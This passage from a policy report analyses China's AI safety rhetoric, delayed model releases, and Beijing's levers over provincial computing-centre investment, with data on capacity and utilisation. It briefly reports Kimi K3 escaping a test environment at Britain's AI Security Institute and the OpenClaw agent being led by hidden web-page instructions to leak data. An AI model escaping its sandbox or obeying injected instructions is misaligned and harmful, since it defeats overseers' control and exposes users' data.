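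The loss-of-control view concerns only control over the AI system itself, and the surrounding words usually show whether a text means this. TC260's Framework 3.0 almost certainly does, because it discusses whether operators can control a model together with whether they can interrupt it and whether safety tests still work. Xi's safety sentence of April 2025 and the one in the October 2026 Opinions contain no such details, so they would fit the other senses as well.

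Beijing's actions need the same careful interpretation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China groups its hard line on Nvidia chip imports with tighter regulation and a "willingness to slow model releases". She sees all three as parts of a strategy that puts stability and long-term development ahead of a race for the most advanced model. The chip policy may well slow Chinese developers, but it also protects Chinese chipmakers and reduces dependence on the United States, so Beijing would have reason to follow it even if nobody there worried about losing control of AI.

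### What the researchers claim

Schaefer goes further than the other researchers who see a real effect by saying that Beijing is willing to slow down releases, but she gives no example of a model that it delayed. Her comment for DigiChina is mostly a forecast that there will be more testing of what models can do before their release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

Sheehan and Singer are more cautious, writing in October 2025 that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". They added that Beijing "may be giving real weight to what has been predominantly symbolic rhetoric on safety" through its more technical work on risks. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

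Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, attributes the change to the improved quality of Chinese models. When those models lagged behind, officials treated model safety as a distant concern and regulated how companies used the models. Now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones, the risks are more immediate. But Lu leaves open whether the new rhetoric is "strategic or opportunistic", because a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. None of these researchers argues that worry about loss of control has reduced AI investment.

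### Models and services that safety concerns held back in 2026

The clearest case of a delay is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai presented it in mid-August 2026 but held back its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw the release.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to their knowledge, "the first time a Chinese lab is publicly justifying a delayed open release" with safety considerations, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject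 malicious tasks.

The weights were public by 22 October, so the delay lasted at most about ten weeks. Z.ai had already trained the model, so the delay saved no training costs. Z.ai was not avoiding the dangerous ability either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were fine-tuning their open models for cyber tasks while some American developers slowed their releases. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and presented GLM-5.3 as helpful to defenders.

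Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, also took a step against hacking. The consultancy Concordia AI summarized the step as "Kimi curbs cyber offense" in an October 2026 headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

Z.ai and Moonshot were guarding against misuse, meaning people using a model to attack others. A model acting against its users' intentions is a different danger, although skill at hacking could also make it easier for a model to break out of its restrictions. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, the Straits Times reported. Concordia AI wrote in the headline on its risk monitoring for early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving "while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates".

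Both measures also appear to be company decisions, and only central action counts as restraint in the sense used here. The companies may have acted partly because they expected regulators to step in. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that the rules might be about to change.

The government itself has acted against several AI products, for a variety of reasons:

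- **OpenClaw.** In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned users about this AI agent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the risks included hidden instructions on web pages that make the agent leak data, malicious plug-ins and misunderstandings of what the user wants. The last of these comes close to a small-scale loss of control. The Ministry of State Security added a warning about misinformation.
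- **Jianying and Jimeng AI.** The cyberspace regulator sanctioned these two ByteDance apps in 2026 because they had broken the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.
- **AI companions.** Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a ban that protects young users. It has a direct effect on income, because companies lose a group of customers.
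- **Exports of AI cyber tools.** In October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters of some of them would have to register in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal would prohibit the generation of malicious code and restrict tools that discover vulnerabilities. Concordia AI's newsletter called it "not the end of open weight".

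The export proposal could reduce sales abroad, but it would still let companies build the same tools for Chinese customers. It may also have more than one motive. Arcesati had already noted in July that talk of export controls could reflect fear that Chinese know-how would leak to other countries.

Since 2023 companies have also needed a security assessment, a large part of which concerns content, before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Regulators could use the same procedure to stop a model that resists shutdown. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title, which refers to Mythos, an American model with strong hacking skills. China is also developing new tests, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state-led benchmark deals with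 concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up.

### Whether limits on use reduce investment

Sceptics reply that these measures govern what companies do with AI but don't limit how much they invest. For example, the regulator sanctioned two ByteDance apps in the same year that the company raised its spending plans several times over. In October 2026, less than a month after TC260 warned about self-improving AI, DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion from investors, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Tencent, which knows Chinese regulation well, was backing the round.

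Rao reports that in September 2026 Beijing also dismissed American calls to develop AI more slowly, and a Chinese state newspaper described such calls from Anthropic, a leading American developer, as a "Cold War" tactic. Distrust of the United States may explain part of this reaction, because a government could fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down on a rival's advice. But if Chinese leaders were already holding back AI investment on safety grounds, they could easily have said so and claimed credit abroad.

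The scarcity of published safety results suggests that Chinese regulators have not made proof of safety a condition for release. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and for just nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run further tests in private, but such a condition would have given them good reason to publish more results.

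The best answer to the sceptics is that limits on use also lower the return on investment. Suppose a developer spends 1 billion yuan on a model that will bring in 100 million yuan a month for fifteen months, until a better model replaces it. If safety tests delay the launch by two months and the better model still arrives on time, the developer's profit falls by 40%, from 500 million yuan to 300 million. Some models with thinner margins would no longer be worth training. Investors who expect such delays would put in less money from the start, even if no official mentioned their budgets.

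The known cases fit this argument poorly, though it is sound in principle. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still sell access to the model on its own servers. Delaying the release may even raise its income, because customers who would have run the model themselves for free have to pay in the meantime. Schaefer observes that Chinese companies are already tempted to keep their models closed because training costs are rising. If safety rules also pushed them to do so, AI could become a more attractive investment.

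Safety work also costs money, and much of it counts as AI spending. Developers who have to monitor and interrupt their agents need engineers and computing power. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. If people trust AI agents more because they can stop them, hospitals and banks may buy more agents. Safety rules could either raise or lower total investment.

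Long delays to the release of the largest models would cost developers money, because they have already paid for the chips and earn nothing until they can sell access. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release, and China can turn guidance into binding standards within months. A rule that kept models with dangerous abilities off the market altogether would give investors a reason to spend less on training them. The framework of September 2026 describes those abilities in detail, but its guidance to developers is to manage the risk while innovation remains the first priority.

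## Whether Beijing can make provinces stop

The three readings depend to different degrees on whether anyone obeys the warnings. On the economic reading, local governments have to build less than they planned, and on the redirection reading, they have to give way to national hubs. The loss-of-control reading depends less on obedience because it mainly concerns the release of models, which regulators have separate powers to control. A question from Xi changes a local budget only if planners then refuse a project, the finance ministry holds back bonds, a bank declines a loan or an official fears for his career.

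### Project approval and provincial plans

The NDRC can't refuse most data centres, because companies don't need its approval to build them. The State Council's regulation on company investment, *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例* (2016), requires approval only for projects that affect national security, the national distribution of major industries, strategic resources or important public interests. Companies register all other projects with a local office. Ordinary data centres are not on the State Council's list of projects that need approval, *政府核准的投资项目目录(2016年本)* (2016), so a company can usually go ahead after registering with a city that wants the project.

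Government projects face closer checks. Officials must approve a proposal, a feasibility study, a preliminary design and a cost estimate. Some cities have avoided these steps by having a state-owned company register the project as its own. In April 2026 the State Council's General Office banned this in Document 13, a set of rules on investment approval. Wen Yanfang (2026), in *从“13 号文”看城投转型及未来投资方向*, an analysis for the rating agency Dagong, explains that the rules treat a project as a government project if the government supplies the money or would in effect have to repay the debt, whoever registers it. Many computing centres owned by local financing vehicles could fall under this rule.

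Document 13 also contains what may be Beijing's strongest tool against a rush. If competition in an industry is disorderly, ministries may suspend approvals and registrations for the whole industry with the State Council's consent. Authorities must also refuse land, energy, water and finance to projects that the state has banned. A suspension for computing would stop private builders as well as public ones. But the State Council called for more building at its September 2026 meeting on the computing network.

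The General Office wrote Document 13 to "further expand effective investment", according to Xinhua's *China to further reform investment approval system to boost efficiency* (2026). Wen quotes the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, as saying in March that the "six networks" and other priority areas would draw more than 7 trillion yuan of investment in 2026. On 30 July the NDRC asked planning departments to build computing facilities in an orderly way and to stop the fall in total investment, the financial news site JRJ reported. A provincial planner who cancels a computing centre makes it harder to stop that fall.

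The Five-Year Plan gives planners some grounds for rejecting local computing projects. The text printed in Hubei Daily (2026) gives priority to the national hubs and allows other regions to develop computing "moderately" if they have suitable conditions and users who need quick responses. A remote county would struggle to meet those conditions. Since October, provincial planning departments have also had to control the plans of their cities and counties. Yet NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, China.com.cn reported.

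Provincial debt is another reason to refuse projects. Document 47, which Wen dates to January 2024, allows twelve heavily indebted provinces to start few new government projects other than public welfare projects and major national ones. The twelve include Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Chongqing. Each of these five hosts a national computing hub or part of one, so the exception for national projects may cover much of what they build. In June 2026 Chongqing's city government set a target of 100 exaflops of AI computing by 2027. It also wants to help companies build ten-thousand-chip clusters in Xinjiang.

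### Subsidies, investment deals and government funds

Fair-competition review is supposed to stop cities from using public money to favour particular companies. Under State Council regulations in force since August 2024, officials who draft a policy must check its effect on competition. They may not give selected firms special tax breaks or subsidies without a legal basis or the State Council's permission. The local market regulator helps review a local government's policies, but it is part of that government.

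Computing vouchers are hard to challenge under this review. Shenzhen's are open to any company that meets the conditions, so they don't obviously favour one firm. The regulations also exempt policies that promote technological progress, if they have an end date and no less restrictive policy would work. A city could probably defend many AI subsidies on those grounds.

The National Development and Reform Commission reports some progress. In its annual report to the national legislature, *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), it counted more than 2,300 documents that officials had revised or abolished because they hindered market access. It also found that local governments had become noticeably more careful about the rules when attracting investment. The figure covers all industries, so it is weak evidence about AI.

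On 1 August 2025, two weeks after the press published Xi's question, the NDRC promised uniform national standards for the deals that cities offer to companies. Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out ‘Involution’ and Unfair Competition* (2025) reported that the standards would specify which practices Beijing encouraged and which it prohibited. A ban on a particular tax refund can keep two cities from outbidding each other for the same data centre, but it does not prevent either city from building one itself.

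The General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), issued in January, bars local governments from setting up funds to attract companies from elsewhere. It also requires counties to get permission from a higher level of government before starting any new government investment fund. But the General Office also wanted fund managers to take more risk. A rich city could comply with the rules easily, and Shenzhen announced its 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics in February.

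### Special bonds and Document 52

Beijing controls local government bonds more tightly than company projects. The finance ministry gives each local government an annual quota of special bonds, which mostly pay for infrastructure. With a smaller quota, a city might have to choose between a computing centre and a hospital.

In 2025 the central government instead raised the total quota for new special bonds by 12.8%, to a record 4.4 trillion yuan, according to S&P Global (China) Ratings' *2025 两会政策解码* (2025). The agency's *2025 年中国财政政策* (2025) said the emphasis in distributing the quotas had moved from preventing risk to promoting growth.

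Document 52, which the State Council's General Office published on 25 December 2024, made it easier for local governments to spend money from special bonds on computing. Until then, they could use the bonds only for 11 types of major project. Now they can use them for anything that is not on a list of exclusions, according to Trivium China's *Local governments get more flexibility over SPBs* (2025). The list includes office buildings for officials, vanity projects and theme parks, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024).

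The list also excludes projects with no income, but that rule doesn't exclude a computing centre with a few customers. Local officials can cite the list to justify a project. The government of Shanzhou, a district in Henan province, quoted it in the section of a bond filing that explained why its use of the money complied with the rules.

More important for AI, Document 52 changed the rules on project capital, the share of a project's cost that the owner must provide before banks lend the rest. It let bond money serve as capital for computing equipment and raised the maximum share of a province's special bonds for construction that could be used as capital from 25% to 30%.

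If a province has 100 billion yuan of such bonds, the new ceiling lets it use 30 billion as capital instead of 25 billion. If capital has to cover a fifth of a project's cost, each yuan of bond money used this way can bring in four yuan of loans. The extra 5 billion can therefore support projects worth 25 billion, though only part of that would go to computing.

Document 52 also relaxed two checks on bad projects. Ten provinces and Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, may now approve their own bond projects. If a project earns too little, local governments may repay its bonds with budget subsidies or income from other projects, according to Cheng (2025), in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System*, an article in Caixin's weekly magazine. For example, a city can keep up bond payments for an empty computing centre with income from a car park. Sheng wants to reverse this for computing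 by requiring each project to cover its own debt.

### Bank credit

Bank regulators can slow an industry without publishing a rule, by telling banks to lend less to it. Chinese bankers call this "window guidance". The largest banks rarely ignore such guidance because the state controls them. Since 2023, banks have already been under instructions to limit new loans to local financing vehicles in heavily indebted regions.

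The NDRC says that more than 82% of financing platforms had ended operations by the end of 2025, and that the platforms' outstanding debts had fallen by more than 74%. But many of these platforms still exist as ordinary state-owned companies, which can still order chips. Wen quotes a budget report in which Jiangsu province warned that state companies could turn into new platforms.

Public signals point towards more lending for computing. Bank of China, for example, promised 300 billion yuan only weeks before the October Opinions.

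### Penalties for officials

The liability clause of October 2026 had a forerunner in April. Document 13 makes officials responsible for life for their decisions on government projects. If they break the rules and cause major losses or serious harm, the authorities must hold both leaders and those directly involved to account. On paper, a mayor can no longer escape blame by moving to another post before a computing centre fails. Investigators still have to prove that someone broke the rules, and the clause does not cover purely private projects.

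Fear of blame changes what officials do. Cheng reports that local governments had been cautious with special bonds, probably because they feared being held accountable for the debt, and that strict audits made them hesitate to use bonds as project capital. In the first half of 2024 they issued only about 38% of the year's quota. Document 52 was partly Beijing's response to this caution. It loosened the rules and ordered faster issuance.

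Officials also weigh the risk of punishment against the rewards for following central programmes. In April 2026 the mathematics school of East China Normal University gave its Party members a reading pack that opened with Xi's remarks on the "correct view of political achievements". In one, from 2012, he said that officials must not always keep their eyes turned upwards. Yet after 2013 the mayors who adopted central policies fastest were more likely to win promotion. Beijing now warns mayors against rushing into new industries while also asking them for more AI.

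### How the anti-involution campaign grew

The campaign began in July 2024, when the Politburo asked industries to discipline themselves and avoid "involution-style" competition. That December, the annual meeting that sets economic policy extended the campaign to local governments, because subsidies were keeping weak producers in business. On 1 July 2025, Xi chaired a meeting of a Party commission on the economy that called for an end to disorderly price competition and the closure of outdated factories.

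The legislature had revised the law against unfair competition a few days before that meeting. Later that summer, the NDRC promised to survey companies' costs, control overcapacity in important industries, and revise the Price Law to deal with predatory pricing.

In March 2026 the NDRC reported that manufacturers' profits had risen 5% in 2025 and said it had made steady progress against involution. But it admitted in the same report that "rat race competition", its English term for involution, remained a prominent problem in some industries. Manufacturing investment grew only 0.6% in 2025. The campaign may have contributed, but so did weak demand, which the NDRC itself blamed for the pressure on investment.

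### Electric cars

In May 2025 BYD, China's largest electric-car maker, cut some prices by as much as 34%, and competitors followed. Less than three weeks later, seventeen carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. A revised State Council regulation on payments to small and medium-sized firms had just taken effect, giving them good reason to do so.

Paying suppliers late had helped carmakers fund the price war. A company that buys 100 billion yuan of parts a year and pays after 150 days owes its suppliers about 41 billion at any time, usually without interest. If it pays after 60 days, it owes about 16 billion and has to find the other 25 billion itself, which leaves less money for discounts. But the promise to pay within 60 days did not specify when the 60 days began or whether carmakers could pay with promissory notes instead of cash.

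In December 2025 the market regulator published draft pricing guidelines that would bar carmakers from selling below cost to drive out competitors. A regulator has to know a company's costs to apply the rule, and carmakers can hide a discount in free equipment or cheap loans. The industry's profit margin stayed at only about 4% in 2025, according to the China Passenger Car Association, so the price war had at most eased.

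Few makers left the market. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 electric-car brands in China in 2024 and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Hozon, which made Neta cars, entered bankruptcy proceedings in June 2025 because it ran out of money, and no regulator had ordered it to close. The NDRC has begun to manage manufacturing licences by company group instead of by maker, which should help brands in the same group share factories.

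Sales of new-energy vehicles still rose 28.2% in 2025, to 16.49 million. Beijing had wanted a less destructive price war and had never asked for fewer electric cars. It made some progress on payments, but the glut of brands remained.

### Solar panels

Solar prices responded more clearly, especially for polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make solar cells. Chinese factories could make more than twice as much of it as buyers needed. In December 2024 more than thirty solar companies agreed to limit their output, but prices kept falling for another half-year. They began to recover in July 2025, after Xi's commission met and the industry ministry called in the heads of leading solar firms. Polysilicon rose from about 35 yuan a kilogram early that month to more than 50 in September.

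The NDRC credits the campaign with helping to reverse the fall in polysilicon, wafer and lithium carbonate prices. It also attributes weaker growth in power output in 2025 partly to slower growth in demand from solar manufacturers and their suppliers, which suggests that factories held back production. Purifying silicon takes a lot of electricity, so this is better evidence than producers' promises, though falling orders would have had the same effect.

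Consolidating the polysilicon industry proved harder. In December 2025 large producers set up a joint company with 3 billion yuan of registered capital to buy surplus capacity and shut it down. Beijing wanted them to make less polysilicon, but the next month the market regulator warned them not to agree on prices, output or market shares. Idle factories can restart once prices rise, so higher prices alone do not show that the surplus has gone.

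In April 2026 the central government stopped refunding value-added tax on solar exports. That put pressure on weak producers without requiring officials to choose which factories should close. Because Beijing controls the tax, it did not need any province to cooperate.

### The chip warning of 2020

Chip plants are a closer precedent for AI because Beijing considers chips too important to do without. Sheng says chips and solar were the right direction, but too many investors rushed in at once.

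The best-known failure was Wuhan Hongxin, known in English as HSMC. Its backers set it up in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in an advanced factory and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. A district of Wuhan owned a minority stake. The main private shareholder had no experience making chips and did not provide the money it had promised. In July 2020 the district government reported that about 15 billion yuan had gone into the project and that it could stall for lack of funds. The company had already pledged its most valuable machine, a Dutch lithography tool for printing circuits, to a bank. It dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced chips commercially.

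The state magazine Outlook counted six chip projects in five provinces, each worth at least 10 billion yuan, that had stopped in just over a year. On 20 October 2020, NDRC spokesperson Meng Wei criticised companies with "no experience, no technology and no talent" for entering the industry, and local governments for launching projects blindly. She said that whoever supported a project would be responsible for it, and that the authorities would name and hold accountable those who caused major losses. Her warning resembled the liability clause of October 2026, though it came only from a spokesperson.

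As a remedy, Meng announced that the NDRC would concentrate chip production in fewer companies and regions and give local governments informal guidance on large projects before they went ahead. Planners now take the same approach to computing by favouring national hubs over scattered centres.

Total chip investment did not fall. SEMI, the industry's trade association, estimated that spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $19 billion in 2020 to $30 billion in 2021 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. New companies also kept entering the industry at first. The South China Morning Post reported that about 15,700 chip-related companies registered in the first five months of 2021, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

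Much of the growth went to companies that could make chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, announced new factories in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin between 2020 and 2022, often with local state investors as partners. Cities that wanted a chip industry could now invest in an experienced company. They still had to spend a great deal, and only a few could attract SMIC.

It is hard to say how much of this shift the warning caused. HSMC had run out of money before Meng spoke, and its collapse alone would have frightened officials in other cities. American export controls gave chipmakers another reason to buy equipment early, so total spending might have risen whatever the NDRC did. But the episode shows that investment in an industry can more than double even while Beijing threatens officials over failed projects in it.

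### When such warnings work

Solar companies supported Beijing's warnings because polysilicon producers were selling at a loss and stood to gain if everyone cut output. A mayor benefits from other cities cancelling their computing centres only if his own then gets more customers. Alibaba and ByteDance lose money on some AI services but see more computing power as the way to beat their rivals, so they have little reason to ask Beijing for limits. Owners of small computing centres in price wars are more like the polysilicon producers and might welcome a halt to new construction nearby.

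The number of builders also affects whether Beijing can restrain an industry. A ministry can call the main polysilicon producers into one room, but hundreds of local governments and companies run computing centres. Carmakers fall between the two in number, and regulators got a common promise on payments from them, although the industry did not shrink much. In AI, Beijing could most easily reach a similar agreement with the few companies that spend the most, but those are also the companies it least wants to slow down.

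Technical difficulty helped weed out weak chip projects. To become a chipmaker, HSMC needed rare machines and experienced engineers as well as a building. A city can open a small computing centre more easily, with a hall, a power connection and servers from a supplier. The centre can run for years with few customers if the city covers its losses, so a failure is less visible and comes too late to warn others.

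On paper, Beijing can make provinces stop, because its strongest tools don't need local help. These include the export tax refund for solar panels, bond quotas and the power to suspend registrations. Bond quotas and suspensions could stop weak local data centres without limiting what Alibaba spends from its own cash, provided that a suspension covered only those centres.

Beijing has less reason to make provinces stop investing in AI than in solar panels, because it wants far more computing. The energy regulator forecasts that computing will use 800 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity by 2030, about 6% of national consumption, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). AI therefore resembles chips more than solar panels. The warnings will most likely cause some weak projects to fail or never start, while the total keeps rising.

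Beijing could show how far it is prepared to go by changing Document 52 to stop bond money from serving as capital for computing equipment. The change would mainly affect local governments. In March 2026, however, the NDRC listed the wider use of special bonds as project capital among its achievements of the previous year.

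## Whether provinces built fewer computing centres

China had more than three times as many computing centres in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Most of the new ones were probably under way before Xi asked his question, so the increase is only weak evidence that provinces ignored him.

### From 150 centres to more than 500

In November 2024, nearly 150 computing centres were running in China, and officials and companies were planning or building nearly 400 more. Sheng and his colleagues took these figures from a survey by the news site China Science and Technology Network. The closest later count comes from Guo, who used data from the industry ministry, CAICT and two research firms. He writes that China had built more than 500 centres by the end of June 2026.

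If both counts use the same definition, at least 350 centres opened in nineteen months. The 2024 survey listed almost 550 centres as running, planned or unfinished, so those projects alone could account for all of this growth. Guo says a centre usually takes two to three years to build, though the fastest he knows of, made of prefabricated modules in the city of Wuhu, took nine months. A typical centre that opened in spring 2026 therefore began in 2023 or 2024. Builders also seem to have abandoned few of the projects on the 2024 list, unless newer ones replaced them.

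A new count of planned and unfinished centres would be a better test, because a warning affects plans first. Guo gives no such number, and the official totals cover only finished capacity.

Other counts include ordinary data centres, so they are much higher than the 2024 count of 150 centres and not comparable with it. Reuters (2025) quoted Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, as saying that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Jiangsu province alone had 284 data centres in operation at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

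Official figures for computing capacity are published more regularly. The December 2025 total comes from the National Data Administration, as reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Guangming Daily's *推动算力产业加速发展* (2026) gives the latest figure, 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. The September 2025 total is calculated from that growth rate.

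| End of | AI computing capacity (exaflops) | Added since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | about 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | about 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

Different agencies published these totals, so the jump at the end of 2025 may partly reflect a different way of counting. Still, capacity grew in every quarter after Xi's question. It grew by 19% from June to September 2026, up from 16% in the previous quarter, so any slowdown in the spring did not last.

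The national total would hardly change if Beijing stopped the small centres that the warnings are mostly about. A hundred centres with a tenth of an exaflop each would add 10 exaflops, less than half a percent of the June total. Newer chips also do more calculations, so capacity can rise while the number of new centres falls. By Guo's figures, telecom operators have 28% of the market, public cloud companies 25% and specialised computing companies 22%. That leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments. If those platforms stopped building, the companies with the other three-quarters could keep growing.

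### Cancellations and limits before Xi's question

Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found 11 data-centre projects cancelled in 2023 and more than 100 in the eighteen months to July 2025, about six times the monthly rate. Reuters took this as a sign that local governments were increasingly worried about their returns.

State investment in such centres had meanwhile grown tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so local governments may have cancelled more projects partly because they had started more. The report does not give the cancelled projects' sizes, and some governments may have reissued tenders later. The report appeared a week after People's Daily printed Xi's question, so nearly all the cancellations came before the question was printed. Public sources offer no comparable count of projects cancelled or merged since then.

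The NDRC had also acted before Xi spoke. According to Reuters, which cited two unnamed people and a document it had seen, the agency began a nationwide assessment of data centres in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One person said the NDRC wanted projects to have a contract with a buyer and to reach a minimum rate of use, but did not give the thresholds.

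These rules could restrain spending much more directly than Xi's question, which forbade nothing. If they worked, the restraint began in March 2025, so comparing construction before and after July uses the wrong date. State investment did not clearly fall at first. It had reached 12.4 billion yuan by July 2025, roughly the previous year's pace, although some of that money must have gone to projects officials approved before March.

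Later complaints suggest that officials enforced the rules unevenly. In November 2026 Economic Daily still recommended that new centres sign up users before approval, rather than look for customers after construction. It would have had little reason to recommend this if planners had required a buyer's contract everywhere since March 2025. Study Times likewise called for stricter approval and registration, and for tight control of inefficient projects outside the national hubs.

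### The plan to resell idle computing power

Beijing also wanted to find customers for existing centres. In 2025 the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom operators on a national cloud service that would sell surplus computing power, Reuters reported. Customers would specify the computing and network capacity they needed, and the service would find machines to supply it. Chen Yili's presentation set 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power across the country under common standards.

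The service would have to overcome two technical problems. Data takes time to travel, and many western centres had missed the East Data, West Computing programme's target of keeping the delay to 20 milliseconds or less by 2025. The centres also use different chips, which need different software. Guo writes that 578 pools of computing resources in all 31 provinces have since joined the network, but that computing becomes much less efficient when a job runs on several kinds of chip.

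The national monitoring platform covers about 70% of computing resources, but this is a limited achievement. Gao Wen of Pengcheng Laboratory described the platform as the first of three stages, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). It is a live database of how each centre is running. Officials can use it to see that a county's chips are idle, but it doesn't create demand for them. In November 2026, Economic Daily reported that centres with different owners still lacked a trusted way to measure and settle sales between them.

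If the plan succeeds, it could weaken the warnings, because a mayor who expects a national service to sell any spare capacity has less reason to cancel a doubtful centre.

### How much of the capacity is in use

Commentators have put the share of the industry's computing capacity in use at both 30% and 71%. The higher figure is often attributed to Study Times, but the newspaper was repeating a number that Xie Cun of the industry ministry announced at a press conference on 20 July 2026, as Zhou and Tang (2026) reported in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*. Sheng and his colleagues cite two other estimates, one by the research institute of the server maker Inspur and one by KZ Consulting, a Chinese research firm.

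| Figure | Date | Source | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | July 2025 | Four people who spoke to Reuters | Utilisation of data centres |
| About 30% | 2025 | Inspur's institute | Average utilisation of AI centres |
| 36.8% | Published October 2026 | Guo | Utilisation of AI computing capacity |
| About 58% | Published August 2026 | KZ Consulting | Rack occupancy |
| 71.4% | End of June 2026 | Industry ministry | Rack occupancy of all computing facilities |

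The main distinction is between racks that hold equipment and chips that do useful work. Sheng and his colleagues report that one 1,000-chip centre in eastern China had equipment in less than half of its racks and used less than 40% of its installed servers, so less than a fifth of its total capacity was in use.

The two occupancy figures also differ by 13 percentage points. KZ Consulting's estimate may be older, and it may cover mainly data centres that rent space to customers, whereas the ministry's covers all computing facilities. Six government departments recommend occupancy of at least 60% for a "green" data centre, and the average meets that threshold only on the ministry's figure.

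Average utilisation of computing centres seems to have risen from about 30% in 2025 to 36.8% in 2026, though the two figures may come from different samples. The average would rise if provinces had stopped building poor centres, but it would also rise if more people used AI, which they clearly did.

Even if utilisation did improve, the amount of idle computing grew. At 30% utilisation, about 550 of 788 exaflops would have been idle in mid-2025. A year later, at 36.8%, about 1,380 of 2,185 exaflops would have been idle, two and a half times as much. The amount in use would have more than tripled over the same period, from about 240 exaflops to 800.

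Owners need some of the unused capacity for busy hours and repairs. Guo reports that servers in clusters of ten thousand chips or more run at only 25% to 40% utilisation. Many of those clusters have long-term customers, so low utilisation alone doesn't show that a centre should never have been built.

### Why some chips stand idle during a shortage

The big technology companies cannot get enough of the best chips. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because it could not buy enough graphics processors, according to an interview with its cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, in China Securities Journal (2026). Economic Daily reported that one leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it had nearly run out of computing power.

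Guo writes that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more demand than they can meet and have already sold the capacity they are still building. Most centres with chips from smaller brands are idle despite the shortage, because moving software to another brand of chip is too costly for developers.

He cites a market estimate that China would need about 2,577 exaflops of high-end AI computing in 2026. National capacity passed that number in September, but the shortage continued because the total counts weak and unpopular chips along with the best ones. A local government that buys more of the weak or unpopular chips raises the national total without helping Tencent.

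Location is another obstacle. Western China had 32.6% of AI computing capacity in June 2026, but only 11% of demand by the estimate Guo uses. The east had 55.9% of capacity and 74% of demand. A western centre can train models for distant customers, but it is less suitable for a self-driving car that must react at once. Guo reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. As companies move from training models to running them for users, more of the demand is for chips nearby.

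Local officials could have seen the problem nine months before Xi's question, when The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* reported idle centres and unsuitable chips in October 2024. The increase to more than 500 centres shows that they kept building during those months.

### The new centres and Beijing's map

China's eight national hubs held more than 80% of its AI computing capacity in the spring of 2026, according to Economic Daily's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026). But the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where most large technology companies would have built anyway. Capacity outside the hubs could still be as much as 376 exaflops, almost half of what the whole country had in mid-2025.

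Jiashan, a little-known county with a 5-billion-yuan data centre, resembles the kind of place Xi had in mind, but it is in the starting area of the Yangtze delta's approved cluster, together with neighbouring districts of Shanghai and Suzhou. The centre's first phase provides 15 exaflops, Frank Chen reports, more than Longgang's centre will have when complete. Local officials intend to use it for training AI models and developing drugs. Because Jiashan is near Shanghai, its centre avoids the delays that affect western centres.

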